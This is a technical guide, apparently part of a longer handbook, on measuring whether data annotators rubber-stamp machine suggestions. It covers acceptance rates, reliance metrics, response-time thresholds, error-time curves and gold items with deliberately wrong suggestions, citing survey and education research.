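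With a team average of 86% and K = 50, the newcomer's rate becomes (20 + 43) ÷ 70, or 90%. Someone who has accepted 970 out of 1,000 stays close to their raw rate, at 96.5%. The right value of K depends on how much annotators' true rates vary, and 50 suits a team whose true rates have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If some annotators get harder items than others, the team should instead shrink each person's excess over their expected rate.

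Shrinkage works less well if most annotators are careful and a few accept everything. Pulling the estimates for those few toward the team average makes those annotators look more careful than they are until they have done more items.

### Runs of acceptances and changes during a shift

An overall acceptance rate can hide a change in behaviour. An annotator who reads carefully all morning and accepts everything after lunch may end the day with an ordinary acceptance rate, but the record will contain a long run of acceptances.

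A team can easily overreact to such a run. The careful annotator's chance of about 0.2% of accepting 40 suggestions in a row applies only to 40 items chosen in advance. A run could start at many places in a record of 1,000 items, so the chance of finding one of at least 40 is about 23%. To keep the chance of flagging a careful annotator below 1%, the team would have to ignore runs shorter than about 60. If the suggestions are 98% accurate, about nine in ten careful annotators will have a run of 100 or more somewhere in 1,000 items.

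The team can also test for clustering without knowing p. It shuffles the order of the annotator's acceptances and rejections several thousand times and records the longest run of acceptances each time. If the real record has a longer run than almost all of the shuffled ones, the acceptances are bunched together. The test only works for an annotator who rejects a reasonable number of items. It also assumes that items arrive in random order, because a batch of easy messages will also produce a long run.

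The team can check for a change during a shift by comparing its two halves. Suppose an annotator accepts 170 of the first 200 suggestions and 190 of the last 200. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If 85% of the suggestions are correct in each half, the overall acceptance rate of 90% means that the annotator missed at least a third of the errors. For the second half alone, the minimum is two thirds.

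Fatigue or growing trust in the model would explain such a rise. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right, and recovered when its reliability varied. But an easier batch or an updated model could also cause the rise, and the team can rule these out by checking whether other annotators working on the same items changed too.

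Beck and colleagues found only a slight rise in overcorrection among annotators who started with three wrong suggestions, and thought the rise might be spurious. So suspicion caused by early errors is not a very convincing explanation for a low acceptance rate later in the session.

### Edits that change nothing

The formula counts a suggestion as accepted if the annotator leaves it unchanged, so the acceptance rate is easy to distort in tasks where people edit text. Suppose an annotator adds a full stop to 12% of the suggested summaries and reads none of them. Their acceptance rate is 88%. If 85% of the suggestions are right, that rate implies that they missed at least 20% of the errors, when they actually missed all of them. They might have added the full stops because they sincerely believe summaries should end with one.

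The team should therefore count a suggestion as changed only if the edit affects something the annotation rules cover. It can remove differences in spacing, capital letters and punctuation before comparing the two versions. If annotators rate how much better the preferred response is, changing "slightly better" to "much better" leaves the suggested winner in place. This counts as a correction only if the project uses the strength of preference. The team also has to apply the same rule it used when measuring p, or the two figures will not be comparable.

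The number of characters changed is a poor guide to an edit's importance. Inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and moving a decimal point one place changes a figure tenfold, while replacing a whole phrase with a synonym may leave the meaning unchanged.

Even a substantial rejection can have nothing to do with the error. In document checking, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) reports 132 judgements on altered financial documents, of which 15 were "Suspicious". In three of those 15, the reviewers' reasons applied equally to the genuine documents, so they had not found the alteration. Similarly, an annotator who rejects a wrong suggestion for a bad reason still gets credit for catching an error, and if there are only two possible labels, the final label will also be right.

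### How researchers measure reliance on AI advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Eight reported the acceptance rate, which this literature calls the agreement fraction, and eight reported how often people changed their first answer after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether following the advice was appropriate.

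The simplest improvement is to look at right and wrong advice separately, which gives h and m. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, reports an experiment on advice from a model that combines several kinds of input. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain therefore came from items where the advice was right, and there was no sign that explanations helped people catch errors.

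Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that even m, the missed-error rate, combines misses caused by the suggestions with misses the annotator would have made anyway. For example, an annotator might review 100 items with wrong suggestions in a task with two possible answers. Working alone, the annotator would get 60 of these items right and make the same mistake as the model on the other 40. After seeing the suggestions, the annotator switches to the wrong answer on 15 of the 60 and keeps the 40 wrong answers. The missed-error rate is 55%, but the suggestions caused only 15 of the 55 misses. The other 40 reflect the difficulty of the items or the annotator's lack of skill.

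To separate the two, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before showing the advice, and another afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the example, relative self-reliance is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. Cases where the first answer already matches the advice do not count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on themselves.

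Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw no explanations kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but corrected only 30% of their wrong answers when it was right. Explanations raised the second figure to 39% and left the first roughly unchanged. By contrast, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations based on examples made people follow more right advice but also abandon more of their own right answers. An acceptance rate cannot distinguish these results, because following more right advice and following more wrong advice both raise it.

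*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a person's first answer, and defines reliance as the probability that the person follows the model when it disagrees with that answer. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. The person can do worse than this ideal by following the model too often or too seldom overall, which the paper calls reliance loss, or by following it the right number of times but on the wrong items, which is discrimination loss. Measuring either loss requires a score for each outcome, so that a serious error counts for more than a trivial one.

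Under Guo and colleagues' definition, an annotator can accept most of a model's wrong suggestions without over-relying on it. If the model is right 98% of the time and the annotator is much less accurate, the best policy may be to side with the model in nearly every disagreement. That may be fine for a business decision, but an annotator who follows this policy is of little use to a project that needs independent human judgements.

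Schoeffer and colleagues' method is closer to ordinary annotation because it does not require a first answer. They calculate the best and worst final accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate, then score the person from 0 to 1 by where their actual accuracy falls between the two. When the acceptance rate is above p, this score equals the share of rejected suggestions that were wrong. It is about 0.82 for the careful annotator in the earlier table and 0.15 for the one who rejects at random, although their acceptance rates are almost identical.

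| Measure | What the team needs beyond an ordinary log |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Nothing |
| Minimum missed-error rate | Suggestion accuracy, from a blind sample |
| Separate rates for right and wrong suggestions | Right answers for a sample of the annotator's own items |
| Quality score of Schoeffer and colleagues | Suggestion accuracy, and right answers for a sample of the annotator's own items |
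| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | Right answers, and the annotator's answer before seeing the suggestion |
| Reliance and discrimination loss (Guo and colleagues) | Right answers, first answers, and a score for each outcome |

Gold items can supply the right answers, but annotators' first answers, given before they see the suggestion, are harder to collect. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected them, but a working project could probably hide the suggestion at first on only a small random share of items. Annotators must answer those items on their own, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then anchor on their first guess. Someone who accepts every suggestion unread in ordinary work could therefore score very well on self-reliance on those items.

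## Measuring time per item and deciding what is too short

An acceptance rate is informative only after many items, but a single very short time on an item can be a sign of rubber-stamping, even if the team doesn't know the right answer. To measure this, the team needs a log that records how long the annotator had the item in front of them, which many logs don't.

### What a recorded time includes

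Suppose a log holds these events for one item:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:00 | The tool loads the item in the background while the annotator finishes the previous one |
| 09:14:40 | The item appears on the screen |
| 09:14:52 | The annotator scrolls down |
| 09:15:05 | The annotator switches to another browser tab |
| 09:17:05 | The annotator returns |
| 09:17:20 | The annotator presses "accept" |

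The item took 200 seconds if the clock starts at loading, and 160 if it starts when the item appears. The annotator had it in focus for 40 seconds, which is the dwell time. The time to first action was 12 seconds. This measure is most useful when annotators edit text, because it shows roughly how long they read before typing. On a short item with nothing to scroll, the first action is usually pressing "accept", so the time to first action gives no information beyond the dwell time.

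Most faults in a log make times too long, which hides rubber-stamping. This happens when items are preloaded or left open over lunch. If an annotator opens ten items in ten tabs, the time recorded for each may include work on the others. In Rzeszotarski and Kittur's study of crowdworkers, the platform's times differed from time on task by 21 seconds on average, which is enough to hide a three-second answer. Counting only the time an item is in focus removes most of these errors.

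Faults that make times too short are more dangerous, because they cast suspicion on careful people. Some logs store only the moment of submission, so the team has to calculate durations from the gaps between submissions. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, did this with a survey of a Dutch panel. This method works when people answer one question at a time. But if an annotator reads 20 queued items over half an hour and then submits them together, 19 of the gaps will be close to zero. A tool that sends answers to the server in batches creates the same pattern. An annotator who studies an item, saves a draft and submits it the next day will also seem to have spent only seconds on it if the log covers just the last visit.

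What counts as too short also depends on the speed of the interface. Chamberlain and O'Reilly (2014), in *User Performance Indicators In Task-Based Data Collection Systems*, analysed Phrase Detectives, a game in which players mark what a word such as "his" refers to, or agree or disagree with another player's interpretation. The median time for marking a word was three seconds on the game's own website and six in the Facebook version. Nearly a third of the website's responses took two seconds or less, but almost none of the Facebook ones did. Chamberlain and O'Reilly suggest that the website attracted more spam and that the Facebook version loaded more slowly. A response under three seconds would therefore not be equally suspicious in the two versions.

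### Time fields in annotation tools

The name of a time field rarely makes clear what it measures, so the team has to check the documentation. For example, the annotation tool Label Studio has a field called lead time. According to HumanSignal's *Member performance dashboard*, this runs from when the annotator opens a task until they press "Submit" or "Update". It includes idle time and adds up over several visits. Idle time and earlier visits can only lengthen it, so a three-second lead time is good evidence of a hasty answer, but a three-minute lead time may be mostly idle time.

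Label Studio measures review time separately, from when a reviewer opens someone's annotation until they act on it or move away. This includes idle time while the window is in focus. The team needs to know which of the two fields its project fills. It also needs times for single items, which managers can get by downloading the timeline from Label Studio. The dashboard's averages can hide very short times. For example, an annotator who spends two seconds on half of the items and 118 seconds on the rest averages a minute per item.

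The timer in V7, another annotation tool, pauses when the annotator moves to another browser tab, while the file is loading, or when more than 60 seconds have passed since the last action (V7, *How Annotation time is recorded*). The 60 seconds before the pause still count (V7, *Reporting Quick Start Guide*). V7 may therefore record only one minute for someone who reads a long document for three minutes without touching the mouse. This won't push anyone below a ten-second threshold, but it makes long items seem quicker than they are, which matters if the team calculates thresholds from the usual time.

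Dataloop, a third tool, treats a tab as idle as soon as it loses focus, unless the tab stays visible on another screen. When annotators classify items in bulk, its clock starts when they select an item and stops when they set a class. If an annotator looks over 50 thumbnails, selects them all and labels them two seconds later, the clock does not count the time spent looking.

Pausing the timer whenever the annotator leaves the tab also excludes some real work. In *Characterizing Time Spent in Video Object Tracking Annotation Tasks*, Rechkemmer, Williams and colleagues (2023) studied 40 full-time annotators who marked vehicles in video and found that 68% consulted the guidelines during the task as well as before it. The interface log couldn't capture that time. Annotators' own estimates of their time are not a reliable substitute, because they differed significantly from the logged times.

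The times are easier to interpret if the log also records scrolling and when the guidelines or a source document are open, so that the team can add that reading time back. If two responses do not fit on the screen and the annotator accepts the suggested winner without scrolling, they never saw the end of at least one response, however long the item was open. The log should include the window size too, since someone with a large monitor may not need to scroll. For tasks like checking a figure against a company report, the useful event to record is opening the report, if it is behind a link. Opening the report doesn't show that the annotator read it, but an annotator who never opened it can't have checked the figure.

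### A floor from reading speed

The simplest threshold is based on how long the item takes to read. Adults reading English silently average roughly 238 words a minute, so they need about 30 seconds to read 120 words and can read about 12 words in three seconds. A rater comparing two 300-word responses would need about two and a half minutes to read both.

An average reading speed is a poor limit for judging single items, because about half of all readers are faster. Zhang and Conrad set their limit at 300 milliseconds per word, or 200 words a minute, which they note is slower than college students typically read. Their 5,523 respondents answered faster than this on an average of 15 of 54 questions. Zhang and Conrad used the limit only to find people who were often fast, not to judge individual answers.

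To decide whether an individual answer was too fast, the team needs a speed at which hardly anyone could read properly. At 100 milliseconds per word, or 600 words a minute, the minimum time is 12 seconds for 120 words and one minute for the two responses, which total 600 words. The exact speed is a judgement, but the team can check it against the fastest times of people it trusts.

The word count should cover only what the annotator has to read. If five items in a row share the same long prompt, the annotator needs time to read it only for the first. Someone checking one figure in a table of 500 numbers needs to read only the row it is in. A word count doesn't help with images, but the length of a text does affect time. In a sample of 100,000 responses from Phrase Detectives, players took longer to agree or disagree with an interpretation when there was more text to read.

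Survey researchers also use a flat limit of two seconds per question. Bowling, Huang and colleagues (2023) count the questionnaire pages that a person answers in less than two seconds per question, and credit the idea to earlier work by Huang. People can read about eight words in two seconds, so the limit suits a questionnaire made up of short statements. For annotators reading long documents, it would catch only the most blatant rubber-stamping.

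Short times can help confirm carelessness, but they don't identify every case. *Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys* (Huang, Curran and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of detecting careless answers from 725 undergraduates. Response time had high specificity but only moderate sensitivity, so it rarely flagged careful people but missed many careless ones.

Pew Research Center had even less success with a time limit for whole surveys. The median respondent took seven minutes, and Pew flagged anyone who finished in under three. This missed 87% of the respondents it had identified as bogus. In its crowdsourced sample, the bogus respondents took longer than the others, with a median of 701 seconds against 489. A limit on total time can miss someone who rushes half of the questions and then leaves the page open. Even so, the result is a good reason not to clear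 an annotator just because their times are long.

### A fraction of the usual time

Educational researchers have worked on the same problem since at least the 1990s. When a test has no consequences for pupils, some answer before they could have read the question, which researchers call rapid guessing. *Comparing different response time threshold setting methods to detect low effort* (Soland, Kuhfeld and Rios, 2021) describes how methods for detecting it developed. In 2005, Wise and Kong plotted the response times for each question and looked for a separate peak of very fast answers. Nearly every question had one below ten seconds.

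Inspecting thousands of plots by eye is slow, so in 2012 Wise and Ma proposed a rule that an answer is too fast if it takes less than 10% of the question's average time, with a maximum threshold of ten seconds. If people take 90 seconds on average, the threshold is nine seconds. Wise and Ma supported the rule by showing that answers below the threshold were right about as often as random guesses, which is 25% of the time with four options. The rule also flagged mostly the same answers as visual inspection.

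Later work suggests that the 10% threshold misses many low-effort answers. Wise and Kuhfeld studied pupils who had made little effort on a test and took it again soon afterwards. Correcting the first scores for answers below the 10% threshold removed about a third of the distortion, while thresholds of 20% or 30% removed two thirds or more. Wise and Kuhfeld acknowledge that the higher thresholds may also flag pupils who were not guessing but had spent too little time on the question.

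When the team applies this rule to annotation, using the average can make the threshold too high or too low. If nine annotators take a minute on an item and a tenth leaves it open for half an hour, the average is 234 seconds and the 10% threshold is 23 seconds. Using the median instead gives a threshold of six seconds. Widespread rubber-stamping is harder to deal with. If nine annotators in ten take four seconds and the tenth takes 120, the average is 15.6 seconds and the threshold is 1.6, so nobody falls below it. The median wouldn't help, because it would be four seconds and lower the threshold to 0.4.

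The team can avoid this by calculating the usual time from people it knows to be careful, such as those who labelled the blind sample. People may take longer without a suggestion, so the blind times need some reduction. The two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* took about 50% longer, so dividing by 1.5 would be a reasonable start for a similar task.

Thresholds much closer to the usual time mostly flag people who just work fast. MeasuringU, a user research company, summarises a comparison of survey respondents who were 30%, 40% or 50% faster than the median time for a page. The 30% threshold flagged 20–25% of the sample, and the 50% threshold flagged 3–11%. The researchers found no significant differences in how the fast groups answered, so someone who takes half the usual time may well have read everything.

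### Finding two groups in the times

If some annotators read items and others stamp them, their times should form two clusters. A mixture model looks for these clusters automatically. The team first takes the logarithm of each time, because a few very long times would otherwise stretch the distribution to the right. It then fits two bell curves to the logged times:

f(y) = π₁ · f₁(y) + π₂ · f₂(y)

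Here y is the logged time, f₁ and f₂ are the fast and slow curves, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of answers that belong to each. The threshold is the lowest point between the two peaks. Suppose one group centres on 4 seconds and the other on 60, and both have the same size and the same spread on the log scale. The lowest point is then halfway between them on that scale, at √(4 × 60), or about 15 seconds.

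The model does not label the clusters it finds, and if a project mixes five-word messages with long documents, they may only separate short items from long ones. Educational researchers avoid this by fitting each question separately. The questions that Soland and colleagues studied had about 14,700 answers each on average, but an annotation item usually has between one and five, which is too few for this approach. The team can instead group items of similar type and length, or divide each time by the item's expected time before fitting the curves.

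The data may also contain more than two clusters. When Soland and colleagues compared models with one, two and three clusters, two was the best fit for only 807 of the 7,597 questions that had more than one. An annotation team might find stampers, skimmers and careful readers, and would then have to decide whether the skimmers are paying enough attention, which it cannot determine from their times alone.

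### The time below which errors get through

A more direct approach is to find out how much time people need before they start to get answers right. In 2016, Guo and colleagues proposed a way to do this for tests. For each time t, they calculate the share of right answers among everyone who took t seconds or less. They set the threshold where this share rises above the share expected from guessing.

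This method needs two changes when annotators see suggestions. First, the team has to measure how often annotators catch wrong suggestions, because accepting everything unread gives mostly right answers. Second, chance now means rejecting right and wrong suggestions at the same rate, as people who don't read do. The team then looks for the shortest time at which annotators reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The invented figures below are for documents of similar length.

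| Dwell time | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds or less | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 11 of 450 (2.4%) |
| 10 seconds or less | 6 of 130 (4.6%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| 20 seconds or less | 40 of 200 (20%) | 34 of 1,130 (3.0%) |

In the first row, the rates are nearly the same. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. In the third row, annotators are clearly catching errors, and the 20% understates how well they do because it still includes all of the very fast answers. Of the 70 wrong suggestions they handled in 10 to 20 seconds, they rejected 34, or almost half. A threshold of about ten seconds seems right for these documents.

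The method's drawback is that it requires many items with known answers. When suggestions are 85% accurate, finding 200 wrong ones among ordinary items takes more than 1,300 such items. Using gold items with wrong suggestions reduces that number. The method may also produce no threshold if the errors are so obvious that even the fastest annotators catch them, in which case a short dwell time on those items is no cause for concern.

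### How far the methods disagree

Soland and colleagues applied four thresholds to a reading test that about one in four American public schools use. Their data came from 728,923 pupils, and they examined 7,826 questions with at least 100 answers each. They dropped Wise and Ma's ten-second maximum to compare the methods more fairly.

| Method | Questions given a threshold | Typical threshold | Right answers among those flagged |
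|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the average time | 7,826 | Under 10 seconds | Often near 25%, but varied |
| 30% of the average time | 7,826 | 20–30 seconds | About 45% |
| Mixture of two groups | 7,597 | 20–30 seconds | About 45% |
| Right answers no better than chance | 5,987 | Well under 10 seconds | About 25% |

Most questions had four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. The answers flagged by the 10% rule and by the chance-based method look like guesses, but those flagged by the other two methods were right far too often for that. The test adapts to each pupil's level, so pupils get roughly half of the questions right. If every flagged answer came either from a pure guesser or from a fully engaged pupil, about four in five would have to come from engaged pupils to give 45% correct. But many of these pupils probably made some effort, though less than usual. More than 13%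 of the mixture model's thresholds were also above 100 seconds, and few people would call an answer that slow a rapid guess.

The chance-based method was bound to do well in the last column because its thresholds are set to produce that result. The 10% rule's thresholds are not set this way, so its figure is better evidence.

Soland and colleagues, following Wise and Kuhfeld, suggest choosing the threshold according to its purpose. If the result could count against a person, the threshold should be low, so that it does not catch engaged people who work efficiently. Researchers who only want cleaner averages can set it higher. An annotation team could use both thresholds. It might flag an annotator only for answers that took less than 10% of the usual time, but have someone else relabel every item that took less than 30%, since a second label harms nobody even if the first was careful.

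### Measuring the time a task needs with error-time curves

Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015), in *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, controlled the time people had, whereas the methods so far rely on how long people happened to take. They gave crowdworkers short tasks with known answers under a range of time limits, in random order, and the screen stopped accepting input when the time ran out. They then plotted the error rate against the time limit and fitted an S-shaped curve. In one example, workers had a 95% chance of failing with one second and a 10% chance with about two and a half.

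The area under the curve measures the effort that the task requires, and the point where the error rate falls to 10% shows the minimum time that most workers need to do it well. When workers had to find a spelling mistake in a sentence, this minimum was 5.5 seconds, but they took 10.9 seconds when nobody hurried them. Most people can therefore do such a task well in about half their usual time, which is another argument against thresholds close to the usual time.

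The method is cheap for short tasks. Cheng and colleagues recommend using at least seven time limits and ten workers, a setup that cost them less than $5 for a task paid at two cents. With ten workers, 90% of their estimates of the area were within 20% of the true value. Long documents would cost more because each attempt takes longer.

To adapt this to suggestions, a team could show annotators wrong suggestions for documents of one length under time limits of, say, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 seconds, and record how many errors they miss. It should mix in correct suggestions, or people will learn to reject everything. The threshold for a flag should be at the short end of the curve, where people have so little time that they catch almost nothing. The 10% point is more useful for setting pay and deadlines. It is too long for a flag because many people can do the task faster. On difficult items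 the missed-error rate may never fall to 10%, but the curve will still show where extra time stops helping.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a version in which the item disappeared when the time ran out but workers could take as long as they liked to answer. This comes closer to measuring how long someone needs to look at an item, without the time for clicking and typing. For tasks with no known answer, they compared each worker's answer under a time limit with the same worker's answer without one. On a categorisation task, the two differed 82% of the time when workers had half a second and 3% when they had five seconds. The same comparison could show how long raters choosing between chatbot responses need to reach the judgement they would have made without a limit.

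### Honest reasons for a fast answer

In Phrase Detectives, wrong answers tended to take longer than right ones. On the items for which Chamberlain and O'Reilly had expert answers, players who wrongly agreed with an interpretation took 17.7 seconds on average, while those who rightly agreed took 13.5. These items came from the game's early days, when many players were enthusiasts or colleagues of the developers, so there was probably little rubber-stamping. When people are trying, answer time often reflects how hard the item is. Chamberlain and O'Reilly conclude that response times may only be accurate enough to filter out extreme cases.

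Accepting is also faster than correcting because it takes fewer clicks. In the same game, the median time was 5.0 seconds for answers that took one click, 9.8 for two clicks and 12.0 for three. If accepting a suggestion takes one click and correcting it takes three, an annotator's acceptances will be faster even when they read every item equally carefully. The team should therefore compare the time spent on an acceptance with the time spent on other acceptances.

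Experienced annotators may work faster because they are practised or because they are bored. Zhang and Conrad defined persistent speeders as people in the fastest quarter of respondents in both halves of the questionnaire. They found that persistent speeders were more common among people who had joined the panel earlier, and suggested both familiarity and fatigue as explanations. Experience doesn't always save time. In the study by Rechkemmer and colleagues, experienced annotators spent more time editing and deleting their annotations, perhaps because they had become more meticulous.

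In the Dutch survey, more than 40% of respondents aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with fewer than 5% of those aged 65 or over. A single time threshold for all annotators would therefore mostly flag younger ones. Some of the speed did reflect low effort. Persistent speeders gave the same answer to every statement in an average of 1.9 of eight blocks of questions, compared with 1.0 for everyone else, and the difference held in every age group. But persistent speeders still varied their answers in about six of the eight blocks.

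People with strong opinions also answer faster. Zhang and Conrad cite research by Fazio and colleagues in which faster answers went with more extreme ratings, and by Bassili and Fletcher in which people who kept their view when they heard a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed it. Psychologists often explain such results with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, noisy evidence builds up in favour of one option or the other until it reaches a boundary, at which point the person decides. If the boundaries are at +a and −a, the evidence builds up at an average rate v, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second, the average decision time in seconds is

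(a ÷ v) · tanh(a · v)

A strong preference corresponds to a large v. With a = 2, a person with a weak preference (v = 0.25) takes 3.7 seconds on average to choose and picks the option they prefer 73% of the time. With a strong preference (v = 1), they take 1.9 seconds and pick it 98% of the time. The model can represent a suggestion as a starting point closer to the acceptance boundary, which makes acceptances faster. An annotator anchored by the suggestion may therefore accept quickly even after reading the item.

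In this simple form, the model covers the decision but not the reading before it. A strong preference might shorten the decision by a couple of seconds, but it cannot explain how a rater got through 600 words in three seconds. The main exception is a response that is plainly bad from its first line, perhaps because it is in the wrong language. A sensible rater may stop reading there, and a threshold based on the full word count would wrongly flag them. Before drawing conclusions, the team can check whether the fast items have an obvious winner, which takes only a few minutes.

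### Setting thresholds by item and comparing each person with themselves

The threshold for a too-short time has to depend on the item. A single five-second threshold would flag someone who spends three seconds on a five-word message and pass someone who spends six seconds on a 300-word document. Few annotation items have enough answers to calculate a separate threshold for each, so the team usually has to estimate the expected time from the item's length and type.

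It can then adjust for each person's usual pace:

expected time = usual time for this type of item × annotator's usual pace

If an annotator normally takes 70% as long as colleagues on the same types of item, the expected time for a document that usually takes 60 seconds is 42 seconds. An answer after 30 seconds is unremarkable for this annotator, but four seconds is less than a tenth of the expected time. The comparison also shows changes within a day, such as times on similar documents falling from 40 seconds in the morning to six seconds in the afternoon. As with a rising acceptance rate, the team should check whether colleagues' times on the same batch changed too.

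Comparing people only with themselves would miss the worst offenders. Someone who has accepted every document after four seconds since their first day has a usual pace of 7%, so four seconds is their expected time. Such habits can last. In the Dutch survey, 65% of the people in the fastest quarter during the first half of the questionnaire were also in it during the second. The team should therefore keep the reading-speed floor as an absolute minimum for everyone. It can also estimate each person's pace from items they labelled without a suggestion.

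One fast answer may be a slip of the finger or a duplicate that the annotator recognised. Wise and Kong therefore calculated the share of questions on which each pupil took long enough to have tried, and a team can do the same for annotators. There is probably an innocent explanation if someone falls below the threshold on 2% of items, but it is hard to think of one if they do so on 60%.

The team can also check whether an annotator slows down for longer items. Suppose one annotator averages 8 seconds on 50-word items, 20 on 150-word items and 41 on 300-word items, while another averages 4, 4 and 5. The first is quick, but their times rise with the length of the text, as they would for someone who reads it. The second's times hardly change, which suggests that they make little use of the text when deciding. This check needs no threshold and doesn't penalise fast readers. It fails when the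 work doesn't depend on the length of the text, for example when the figure to be checked is always in the first line of the document.

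## Checking with gold items whether wrong suggestions are caught

A gold item can show that an annotator accepted a particular error, because the team already knows that the item's suggestion is wrong. A high acceptance rate and short times per item only suggest that the annotator misses errors.

### Why the suggestion has to be wrong

Suppose a team picks 20 gold items at random from work where 85% of suggestions are correct. About 17 will have a correct suggestion and 3 a wrong one. An annotator who accepts everything unread gets 17 items right, a score of 85%. A careful annotator who accepts 97% of correct suggestions and catches 80% of wrong ones averages about 19. Both pass if the pass mark is 80%. On the 17 items with correct suggestions, the annotator who reads nothing scores slightly higher. When 98% of suggestions are correct, about two thirds of random 20-item sets contain no wrong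 suggestion, so they cannot detect rubber-stamping.

Gold items with right suggestions measure overcorrection, and the team needs some because an annotator who rejects everything catches every wrong suggestion. Five or ten are enough to expose that habit, but not to measure an ordinary overcorrection rate. Someone who overcorrects 3% of the time will accept ten right suggestions in a row 74% of the time, and someone who overcorrects 10% of the time will do so 35% of the time. Annotators can also fail these items because they are confused about the rules. Beck and colleagues included one table with a right suggestion that only 21% of crowdworkers judged correctly, because they had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see that it was right.

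Rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as catching the error, even if the annotator's replacement is also wrong. The team should therefore score the replacements separately, as a measure of how well the annotator knows the task.

### Collecting and adjudicating the errors

The blind sample already contains suitable items. In the earlier example, 60 of the 400 suggestions were wrong, and these are real model mistakes. The people who labelled the sample have seen these items, so the team should use them to test other annotators.

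Blind labels can be wrong too, so two experts should independently examine all 60 items. For each item, they see the suggestion and the blind label in random order, without being told which is which. An item enters the gold set only if both experts reject the suggestion and can point to the word, number or rule that makes it wrong. The expert who adjudicated disagreements on the *WhoSaidIt* project also analysed the model's recurring errors. A list of such errors helps the team check that its gold set includes the common ones.

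Klie and colleagues mention comparing each annotator with the majority as a cheaper substitute for expert answers. This fails when most annotators rubber-stamp, because an annotator who catches an error disagrees with the majority and scores lower.

The gold set must exclude ambiguous items. Suppose the model labels "you're insane" as abusive, and the experts can't agree whether it is an insult or a compliment between friends. An annotator who accepts "abusive" may have thought about it for a minute. In a short test, even a few such items make a careful annotator more likely to get a low score. With ten clear errors, an annotator who catches 80% of them has about a 0.6% chance of catching four or fewer. If three of the ten are ambiguous and the annotator rejects those suggestions only half the time, the chance rises to about 3%.

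Before using the gold items, the team can ask several careful annotators to label them without machine suggestions. If most of the annotators get an item wrong, its gold answer may be wrong or its rule unclear. The share who get it right also roughly indicates how difficult the item is.

Natural errors are scarce when the model is very accurate. If 98% of suggestions are correct, a blind sample of 400 contains about eight wrong ones. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes "programmatic gold", which a team generates from data it already knows to be correct. A team could attach wrong suggestions to some items with confirmed labels. These suggestions should copy the model's real mistakes, since an absurd label would be much easier to catch. Beck and colleagues wrote their wrong suggestions by hand, but modelled them on errors, such as taking a figure from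 the wrong year, that language models made when reading the same kind of table in an earlier study.

Even a gold set of natural errors overrepresents errors people can see, because the blind sample reveals only mistakes that the blind labellers didn't make themselves. An annotator's catch rate on gold items is therefore probably somewhat higher than on ordinary work.

### How many items are enough

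Suppose a careful annotator catches 80% of the errors in the gold set and a rubber-stamper catches 5%, through the occasional glance or random rejection. The team gives each of them ten gold items with wrong suggestions and flags anyone who catches four or fewer. The chance of flagging the careful annotator is

P = Σ C(10, i) · 0.8ⁱ · 0.2¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to 4

which is about 0.6%. The same sum with 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.8 and 0.2 is above 99.99%, so the rubber-stamper almost never escapes. This is a remarkable amount of information from ten items, given how many hundreds an acceptance rate can require.

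Using more than five gold items helps identify annotators who read half of the suggestions properly and accept the rest unchecked, and so catch about 40% of errors. Five would work nearly as well as a larger set if every annotator were either careful or a rubber-stamper.

| Test | Careful (catches 80%) | Reads half (catches 40%) | Rubber-stamper (catches 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items, flag at 1 or fewer caught | 0.7% flagged | 34% flagged | 98% flagged |
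| 10 items, flag at 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 items, flag at 11 or fewer | 1.0% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A 0.6% false-flag rate adds up across people and over time. With 200 careful annotators, the ten-item test flags about one per round. A careful annotator who takes it every month has a 7% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

Ten items are enough to distinguish annotators who catch nearly every error from those who catch almost none, but too few to estimate anyone's missed-error rate precisely. If an annotator catches four out of ten, the 95% interval for the share they catch runs from about 17% to 69%. If a team ranks its annotators by gold score without such intervals, the ranking will mostly reflect chance. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, developed ways to calculate these intervals for individual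 workers and used them to decide whom to remove.

The calculation also treats the ten items as independent. If six of them depend on the same rule, someone who misunderstands that rule will fail all six.

### When typical annotators miss the errors

The 80% figure is an assumption about both the items and the annotator. Beck and colleagues found that annotators caught 31% of the errors that can be seen only with a conceptual grasp of the annotation rules. If all the errors in the test are of this kind and a typical annotator catches them at that rate, the same ten-item test with the same cut-off flags about 83% of typical annotators. Nearly all of those flagged may have read every word.

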